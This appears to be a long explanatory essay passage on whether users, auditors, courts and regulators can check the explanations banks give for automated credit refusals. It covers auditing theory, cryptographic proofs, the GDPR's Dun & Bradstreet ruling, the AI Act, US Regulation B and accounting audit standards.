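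The example is more relevant to images. A saliency map describes how a model responded to one picture, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not expect the linear rule behind it to predict the model's output for almost any other natural picture. Anchors can cover more inputs by superimposing part of one picture on others, but the results are unrealistic. They therefore argue that the true locality of such explanations is extremely small, although they did not measure it.

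### Are users never able to check?

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a collective of users without access to the model is "never in a position to guarantee trust" in it. Their lower bound supports this conclusion when the regions are small enough and the guarantee must hold for every possible model and explainer. It does not show that users learn nothing about an ordinary bank.

The bound describes a worst case. For each auditing method, a troublesome model and explainer exist, but the bound does not show that most are troublesome. The explainer in the proof is also crude, since it predicts "yes" everywhere, even for applicants the model refused, who would notice at once. A subtler construction might give the same result, but the published proof does not contain one.

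Because of the constants in the proof, the bound rules out success only for samples of fewer than a thousand cases when locality is about 0.005%, as in the 10-feature example. The bound is much more informative about how the required sample size grows with the number of features, since with tolerances of 1% each additional feature still nearly triples the bound.

Lending data are also easier to audit than images because they usually come as a table. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that when a table has few features, Anchors can provide useful explanations that outsiders can audit. Their own auditing method shows that pooling works when regions are large. So "never" is too strong a description of what users can do in practice.

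A later result suggests that the smallest region need not determine how much data an auditor needs. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate the average decision within each person's region, which an auditor must do to check an Anchors explanation. They found that the amount of data needed depends on how many cases there can be that all fall outside one another's regions, and on how the model's decisions vary among those cases.

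Suppose there can be at most 20 separate cases. According to a lemma by Bressan and colleagues, the applicants whose regions each cover 0.1% of the population or less then make up at most 4% of all applicants, so the auditor can estimate the average quality of the explanations quite well without examining these applicants closely. But if the bank divides its customers into thousands of small, non-overlapping regions, most applicants may have a tiny region, and the pessimistic conclusion holds again.

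Some methods fall outside the framework. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values from game theory to divide an output among the features, gives scores but no clear region or rule. Most accounts that language models give of their own decisions also lack a clear region or rule. The bounds do not apply to these explanations, but that makes them no easier for users to check. If the letter lists only "repayments −40, income +12", no decision about another applicant clearly contradicts it.

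### What a pool of applicants could do

Pooling is easiest when the bank gives many people the same explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two checks for this case. Consistency is the share who received the same decision among people given the same explanation. Sufficiency, as the paper defines it, is the share who received the same decision among everyone the explanation applies to, whatever explanation they were given.

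For either check, about 150 relevant cases are enough to estimate the share to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of cases, so estimating the share to within 5 points takes about 600. A consumer group could plausibly collect that many if the bank uses a short list of standard reasons.

The consistency check would achieve little in lending, because only refused applicants receive letters explaining a refusal. The sufficiency check is more useful, since it would look for people who got a loan even though their repayments exceeded 35% of income. But the group would need records from successful applicants, who have little reason to contribute them, and would have to persuade people to share details of their income and debts.

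Volunteers are not the random sample that the theory assumes. People who feel mistreated may be more likely to join, so the pool could contain too many odd cases. The bank may also change its model while the group is collecting records, so correct explanations of different versions could seem to contradict each other.

A pool can refute a claim more easily than it can certify one. If the bank states without qualification that it refuses everyone in a certain region whose repayments exceed 35%, a single verified exception disproves the claim. If the rule is wrong for 20% of people in the region, the pool will find an exception after about five relevant cases on average. But if the region covers only 0.005% of applicants, the pool will need about 100,000 records to find those five cases.

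Explanations that pass the check give users only limited assurance. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a close match between the explanations and the model's decisions as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider. If heavy debt is correlated with a certain postcode, a rule about debt can have a low local loss even if the model relies on the postcode. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore still needs applicants who have heavy debts or live in that postcode, but not both.

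### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can choose the inputs does not have to wait for such applicants. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses how much explanations help this kind of auditor test for feature sensitivity, which means that changing one feature alone can change the model's decision. The auditor knows the type of model the bank uses but not its details, submits invented applications, and receives a decision and an explanation for each.

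An auditor without explanations can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If 1% of such pairs receive different decisions, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions. This method works for any type of model.

If the model is linear, a single query can show whether it uses a feature such as postcode, provided the counterfactual explanation names the closest possible application that would receive the opposite decision. The shortest route to the boundary between approval and refusal changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model. So if the closest approved application has the same postcode as the refused one, the postcode has a weight of zero and can never change a decision.

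The bank's sentence about repayments does not support this inference. It describes a change that the applicant might be able to make, which may not be the closest one. A different postcode might be a closer change, but she can't easily move.

Other explanations help less reliably. In the worst case, Anchors explanations of a linear model give the auditor no information beyond the decisions. Typical Anchors explanations do help. In an experiment with income data, they let the auditor learn the model at least as accurately with less than half as many queries.

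For decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions, Yadav and colleagues used the path through the tree as the explanation. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree, but in practice the auditor needed far fewer. On credit data, the auditor needed an average of 17 queries to find that a 234-node tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 for random testing. For a 1,030-node tree, the averages were 54 and 905.

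All these savings depend on the provider answering truthfully. If it answers from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to detect this from the answers, and suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and respond instead. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may not be, the auditor has to verify the explanations first. For Anchors, detecting an error of 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples, compared with 100 for random testing without explanations. An auditor who distrusts the bank may therefore do better to ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly.

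In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from decisions alone. They used data from a stroke trial to train models with 25 inputs to predict whether patients would die or need care. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, and mixed these with eight clean ones. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, using a tool that returned only predictions.

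The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also wrote a simplified copy of each model, and on average these copies reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. An audit typically took 16 minutes. The tables were of moderate size, and the auditor could submit as many invented patients as it liked, which no group of real applicants can do.

The AI auditor also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check. Of these reports, 60% failed the check, mostly because they described real but small effects, and 15% described something that the researchers could not find in the model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The study tested audits of models rather than of explanations, but an auditor who can query a model this freely can also test what an explanation claims about it.

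### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can let a user check a single explanation without a pool, chosen queries or access to the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two established tools to do this. The first is a commitment, a published code that ties the bank to one set of model weights without revealing them. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on secret data is correct without revealing the data.

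The system explains each decision with LIME, which generates inputs close to the applicant's, gets the model's decision for each, fits a linear model to the results, and reports the features with the largest weights. The proof shows that the bank carried out these steps correctly with the committed model. The applicant's software and the bank each contribute a random number to the choice of inputs, so the bank cannot select convenient ones.

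The table shows the average costs for small neural networks. BorderLIME first searches for the closest input with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there, because LIME can't produce an informative explanation from a neighbourhood where every decision is the same.

| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
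| Size of the proof | 10.4 kilobytes | 18.3 kilobytes |

These figures are for the way of weighting nearby inputs that needs less computation. Across all versions of standard LIME, a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, a bank that refuses 100,000 people a year would need about 104 days of computing on a 64-processor server like the one in the study. With BorderLIME it would need most of a year. A bank seems able to afford that much computing, and applicants would hardly notice the time it takes to check a proof.

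However, the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, the other models combined five or six decision trees, and the data had between 14 and 23 features. A proof for a large language model would require far more computation, and these experiments don't show how much.

The proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME may still describe that model poorly, and the proof offers no protection if the model was corrupt from the start. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues present their system as one of several safeguards that trustworthy explanations would need. A regulator would therefore have to examine the model and the explanation method before relying on the proofs.

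Cryptographic certificates can also cover properties of the model. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate may not hold for new data if the provider already knew the audit data it is based on. Auditors therefore need fresh data that are independent of the model and its training.

Another kind of proof could reduce the auditor's work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure for checking claims about averages, such as "the model meets this standard in 95% of generated test cases". The owner does most of the evaluations. Ignoring constant factors, if the owner has to evaluate 10,000 cases, the auditor has to evaluate only about 100. A regulator could use this procedure when judging each case requires a human expert, but it would first have to define the standard precisely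 enough for every case to receive a clear yes or no.

### Giving an auditor the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg believe the only way forward is to appoint an auditor with more access to the model. They mention access to its full specification and parameters, or even its training data, but do not say which kind is necessary.

The main benefit is that the auditor no longer has to wait for suitable cases. In the 20-feature example, only one applicant in 1.2 billion is relevant, but an auditor who can run the model can write 100 applications that fall within the region and get all the decisions in seconds. She can also test pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, and use measures that require full access.

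The auditor would still need information about real applicants, because local loss counts only realistic cases. Bressan and colleagues show that even someone who knows a model completely may be unable to estimate its average decision in every region without data on how common different inputs are. The bank's records of past applications could supply this data. If a region is so small that the applicant is the only person in the records who falls within it, the auditor can test the rule only on invented people.

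A regulator could deal with that problem in the criterion itself by requiring every explanation to state its region and cover at least, say, 1% of applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat coverage as a property of an explanation, not a measure of its quality, because nobody knows the ideal size. But a minimum would make explanations more informative and easier to check. The bank might also find that no simple rule matches its model over so large a group, a difficulty that narrow explanations hide. It would then have to choose between using a simpler model and admitting that it cannot explain the decision in this way.

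An auditor's access to the model need not include its weights. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang also let the AI auditor see the weights of two clean neural networks. Its simplified copies reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only submit queries. This comparison is weak evidence about large models, because it covers only two small networks and six runs with the weights. An auditor also needs to see inside the model to test a claim about its internal mechanisms. For a claim about which applicants the bank refuses, unlimited queries may be nearly as good. The bank would also accept queries more readily, because its model is valuable intellectual property, although an auditor who submits enough of them can learn much of what the weights would reveal.

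Under this arrangement, applicants have to trust the auditor instead of the bank. The auditor also needs assurance that the model she receives is the one that makes the decisions, and a published commitment could provide it. Her legal powers determine whether she can demand any of this.

Applicants could still help, because an auditor who examines a model at the bank does not see what the bank sends its customers. They could forward their letters to her, and she could rerun each application on the committed model to see whether it gives the same decision and explanation. She can check each letter separately, so she does not need several applicants from the same region. A random sample of 10,000 letters would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point, however many features the model has.

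## Do laws and audit standards supply the missing criterion?

The auditor can demand the bank's model only if a law lets her, and the bank's duty to explain its refusals also comes from law. Legislators and standards bodies have therefore had to describe an adequate explanation. Their texts usually establish who owes an explanation to whom and rule out some obviously bad explanations. But they seldom specify how much explanation is enough, so two careful auditors can apply the same text to the bank's letter and reach opposite conclusions.

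### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people special rights when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, must provide this information. A lender may not avoid this duty by having an officer sign the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

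The leading ruling on "meaningful information" is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

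Two Austrian bodies judged this explanation and disagreed. In 2019, the Federal Administrative Court found it insufficient because CK could not understand from it how the agency had arrived at her score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it considered the agency's explanation sufficient, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

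CK challenged the city's refusal, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. The expert said the agency had to give her at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had given other people under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify this information by comparing their scores with her own.

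The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires so much. The Court held that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the agency from explaining it. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the agency might meet this requirement by telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

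The judges derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision and express their view of it. They got less guidance from the word "meaningful". The corresponding term emphasises usefulness in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR, relevance in the Romanian version, and importance in the Spanish and Polish versions. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, which adds to the standard without making it more precise.

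The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation, since an organisation could otherwise send her false information. The Court of Justice answered that she can check her own data, and that the agency must explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had sent her. The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. But the judgment does not guarantee CK the list of other people's scores. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides case by case how much she may see.

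### Two readings of one letter

Suppose the bank sends the loan applicant a letter containing its two sentences, and two auditors apply the ruling to it. The first auditor passes the letter because it is short and clear, it tells the applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if repayments had been below 35% of income, and the Court mentioned this form of explanation favorably.

The second auditor fails the letter because the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the bank used, and the letter mentions only her repayments and income. If the model also used her postcode, she cannot contest that, because she does not know about it. The Court of Justice of the European Union added in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that people should also understand how an organisation has used their data.

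The first auditor could reply that a list of every input would hardly be concise. Neither auditor has misread the judgment, because the Court wrote only that a national court "could" find a counterfactual sufficient and left national courts to decide the actual disputes.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes a system's developer from its deployer, the organisation that uses it, but a bank that builds its own lending model is both.

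| Article of the AI Act | Who owes what | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer owes the deployer a transparent design and instructions for use. | Operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. |
| 14 | The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. | The people overseeing it can correctly interpret its output, and can disregard or override it. |
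| 86 | The deployer owes an affected person an explanation on request. | The explanation is "clear and meaningful" and covers the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

Article 13 comes closest to stating a threshold, but whether a system is "sufficiently transparent" depends on what counts as interpreting an output. One auditor might be satisfied if the loan officer can tell that a score of 0.93 means a probable refusal. Another might require the officer to know which facts produced the score, because otherwise she could not recognise when to override it.

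Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it includes decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary by AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited, because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

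People could disagree about the "main elements of the decision" just as the two auditors disagreed about the "main factors" when six factors had roughly equal weight. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants to settle such questions by looking at the purpose of the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This fits the Act's preamble, which says an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This test would exclude a letter that merely describes the bank's procedure, but it does not settle how many factors the letter must name.

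The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also changed the timetable. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by their use, including credit assessment, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Developers of lending models therefore have until December 2027 to comply with Articles 13 and 14.

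It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is in a separate section from Articles 13 and 14, on remedies, and the original timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems do not yet apply to the bank. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether she was entitled to do so.

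### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require them to give the specific principal reasons. The rules also identify some explanations as insufficient. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to achieve a qualifying score.

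The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored and may not omit a principal one. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

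The American rule requires the bank to state accurately which factors counted, and little else. A letter containing only the word "repayments" could therefore be enough, provided repayments were the only principal reason. The same letter would probably fail in the EU because it does not show the applicant how the bank used her data.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points system to select the principal reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below applicants overall. The table shows invented points for one applicant, with the size of each gap in brackets.

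| Factor | The applicant's points | Average among people who only just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments | 10 | 30 (20) | 32 (22) |
| Income | 20 | 32 (12) | 28 (8) |
| Years in current job | 5 | 12 (7) | 30 (25) |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects repayments and income, and the second selects years in current job and repayments. Both letters comply, although the first might prompt the applicant to look for a better-paid job and the second to stay where she is. Choosing between the methods means choosing a contrast, which van Fraassen considered part of every why-question, and the CFPB has left that choice to the lender.

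The commentary accepts other methods if they give results "substantially similar" to these two. This is easy enough to check for a scorecard, which assigns separate points to each factor. A neural network doesn't assign points this way, so the bank would first have to use a feature attribution method to divide the score among the inputs. Krishna and colleagues found that these methods often disagree, so one auditor could accept a ranking that another rejected as too different.

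For a few years, the CFPB gave lenders more specific guidance on AI. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), a circular issued that year barred lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covered the agency's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. DSNews reported the CFPB's view that lenders do not satisfy the law by ticking a box that does not accurately state why they refused the consumer.

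The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center has advised lawyers on how they can still use the withdrawn guidance in litigation (NCLC, 2025). Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it, but the withdrawal removed the agency's clearest statement that a lender whose model cannot be explained is in breach.

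In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices. One affects what an auditor might look for, because the regulation no longer refers to disparate impact, which is discrimination through a rule that seems neutral but disadvantages a protected group. If the lending model refused most people from a postcode where a minority lived, the auditor would have less support in the regulation for objecting, although the law firm notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

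Some states are moving the other way. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state has since adopted rules that extend to decisions about existing loans and set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

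A list of all the data would meet the second European auditor's objection, because the applicant would see whether her postcode was among them, but it would not show her which data mattered. Auditors could apply "all the data" much more consistently than "meaningful information", and two auditors with access to the model would nearly always agree on whether the list was complete.

### Voluntary standards

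The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under these principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, make them understandable to the intended audience, and ensure that they correctly reflect how it produced the output. It should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The second and third principles correspond closely to plausibility and faithfulness, and treating them separately is useful. But NIST sets no passing score for either, and the principles are voluntary.

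IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, is more exact. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, written documentation earns level 1. A function that briefly explains what the system has just done earns level 3, and one that tells the user what the system would do in a given situation earns level 4. An auditor can check whether the loan officer's software has such a function, and other auditors should agree with her. Checking whether the function's answers are good enough is much harder, and a high level would not prove that they are.

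In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, which describes methods of explanation and the objectives they can serve for different stakeholders over a system's life. It can help the bank choose a method that fits its purpose. The specification offers guidance but sets no pass mark, so an auditor who wanted one would have to supply it.

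Under the *AI Assessment Catalog*, first published in 2021 by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, developers instead set their own criteria. They first analyse the application's risks in areas such as fairness, transparency and reliability. They then choose criteria, justify them, and document the measures they have taken to meet them. An assessor examines whether the whole argument is sound.

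This procedure requires the developer to state a criterion for each system in advance and defend it. The bank therefore proposes its own criterion, which might be that 80% of surveyed customers must find its letters clear. An assessor who saw the letters as a service to customers could accept that criterion, while another who remembered that people also rate empty explanations highly would reject it. They would then disagree about whether the bank had justified its choice, which is hardly easier to settle than whether the letter is sufficient.

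*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) criticises existing standards as too high-level. It offers a scoresheet, based on the needs of various stakeholders, for specifying what explanations an application must provide or assessing what it does provide. If the regulator filled in the scoresheet before the bank chose a model, the auditor would at least know which questions the explanations had to address. The regulator would still have to decide which items on the sheet mattered for lending and how good the explanations had to be.

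### What banks and supervisors expect

The people who enforce these texts also disagree about their meaning. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed staff at three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands about consumer credit, credit risk and money-laundering detection. The banks and the authorities differed on how much explainability should cover. The researchers recommended distinguishing between explaining a model and explaining the wider system around it, including the people and procedures that use its output.

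Five organisations in one country are a small sample, and the researchers called the study preliminary. But given the disagreement they found, a bank could prepare a thorough account of its lending model and then learn during an inspection that the authority wanted to know how loan officers respond to the model's advice.

The Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, reports in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) that existing rules for managing the risks of banks' models seldom mention explainability explicitly. The paper also notes that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that there is no universally accepted measure for judging their results. A supervisor who demanded complete explanations might therefore keep banks from using better models.

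Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks with other safeguards. They consider tighter limits for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. They also want supervisors to train staff who can assess AI models. Their proposal makes sufficiency depend on the bank's other safeguards, which is reasonable for a supervisor concerned with bank failures but offers little to the applicant. Close monitoring of the model's accuracy may protect the bank from losses without giving her any idea why it refused her.

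Laws can require audits of algorithms without covering explanations. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates ratios that compare how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, but the law does not require them to judge whether a rejected candidate received an adequate explanation.

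The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. Online platforms that remove a user's post must give that user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, and the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with this and other duties. Audit firms therefore already have to judge whether large numbers of short explanations are adequate. If they published how they decide, auditors of lending models could learn from their methods.

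### How accountants judge "sufficient" evidence

Financial auditors have long worked with an equally vague term. The International Standards on Auditing require them to obtain "sufficient appropriate" evidence before they give an opinion on a company's accounts. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness to its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when a serious error is more likely and less when the evidence is better, but no formula sets the amount, so they use professional judgement to decide when they have enough.

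The profession checks that judgement through the auditor's records. ISA 230, the standard on documentation, requires records that enable an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the original auditor did, what evidence she obtained, what she concluded, and which significant judgements she made. The outsider does not have to agree with her. But an auditor who knows that an outsider may reconstruct her reasoning has to write down reasons that would make sense to someone else.

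Several things make this test workable. Experienced auditors can be recognised by their training, practical experience and knowledge of the standards and the client's industry. Accountants have published rules about what accounts should contain, so auditors do not have to decide what makes a good balance sheet before assessing one. They set a materiality threshold, an amount above which errors could influence readers' decisions, often starting from 5% of profit before tax. They can also get evidence from outside the company, for instance by asking its bank to confirm a balance. Inspectors later review some of the files and can penalise audit firms whose evidence was insufficient.

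Even so, auditors often fail to meet their own standard. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board reported that in 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion. The inspectors tend to select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, in each of these cases trained auditors applied a shared standard and trained inspectors concluded that they had got it wrong. The system works as well as it does partly because inspectors check the auditors' work.

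An auditor of the bank's explanations could adopt the documentation test now. She would record in her file which applications she reran, what she replaced the repayment figure with, how often the decision changed, and why she considered the result good enough. Another auditor could repeat the tests on a stored copy of the model, which is an advantage over accounting, where last year's sales cannot be rerun.

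She lacks most of the rest. No equivalent of accounting rules defines what an explanation should contain, and nobody has established a materiality threshold for omitted factors. She cannot ask a third party to confirm the model's reasons. Few people would qualify as the experienced outsider, and they might have learned quite different methods. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of the field, recommends that lawmakers require audits against clearly defined standards and that auditors be formally evaluated, possibly through accreditation. Requiring that experienced outsiders understand a file achieves much less if they cannot agree on what a good file looks like.

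### In defence of vague terms

Lawmakers often have good reasons to leave terms open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general terms have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but its drafters may not have considered toy cars or roller skates. They could not foresee every case, and until a case arises they have not decided which of their aims matters more. Hart thought it better to let courts settle such questions as they come up than to decide them blindly in advance.

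This approach suits AI explanations especially well because the technology changes so fast. The CFPB's two methods for selecting reasons work better for scorecards than for neural networks. A European law requiring a particular explanation method in 2016 would probably be obsolete today, but the Court's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" covers both scorecards and language models.

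The bank could also meet a fixed checklist without informing anyone. If the regulator required every letter to name three factors, state a percentage and stay under 100 words, the bank could comply by listing three trivial factors and a meaningless percentage. An open term such as "accurate" lets the auditor reject that letter.

Professions gradually work out what such terms mean by discussing cases. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) considers a mortgage applicant with good credit, a stable job and sufficient income, but no proof of legal residency or permission to work. The bank refused the loan because it could not be confident that the applicant's income would continue. The journal advises against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the current income was sufficient. It also advises against "immigration status" and prefers wording such as "unable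 to determine continuation or stability of income".

The first point would persuade almost anyone, and the next bank with a similar case may learn something from it. The second is more debatable. The bank doubted the income because of the applicant's status, so an auditor could argue that status was a principal reason and that the recommended wording hides it. The journal's answer narrows the disagreement and makes it easier to discuss, which is how open terms are supposed to develop.

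This defence depends on a steady supply of decided cases, and it is weaker when the same question keeps coming up. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that precise rules take more work to write, while vague standards take more work each time someone applies them. A rule is therefore worth the effort where similar cases are frequent. A bank that refuses 100,000 people a year faces nearly the same question about its letters each time. A regulator could reasonably fix some of the answers, such as whether the bank must list the data it used, and leave others open.

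Courts will be slow to produce the cases. By October 2019, CK had complained to the data protection authority and won in an Austrian court. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 and sent the case back to Vienna, where a judge still had to decide what the agency must tell CK about a contract worth €10 a month. Few people would persist that long after a bank refused them, and a bank that prefers legal uncertainty can settle with those who do before a court gives its reasons.
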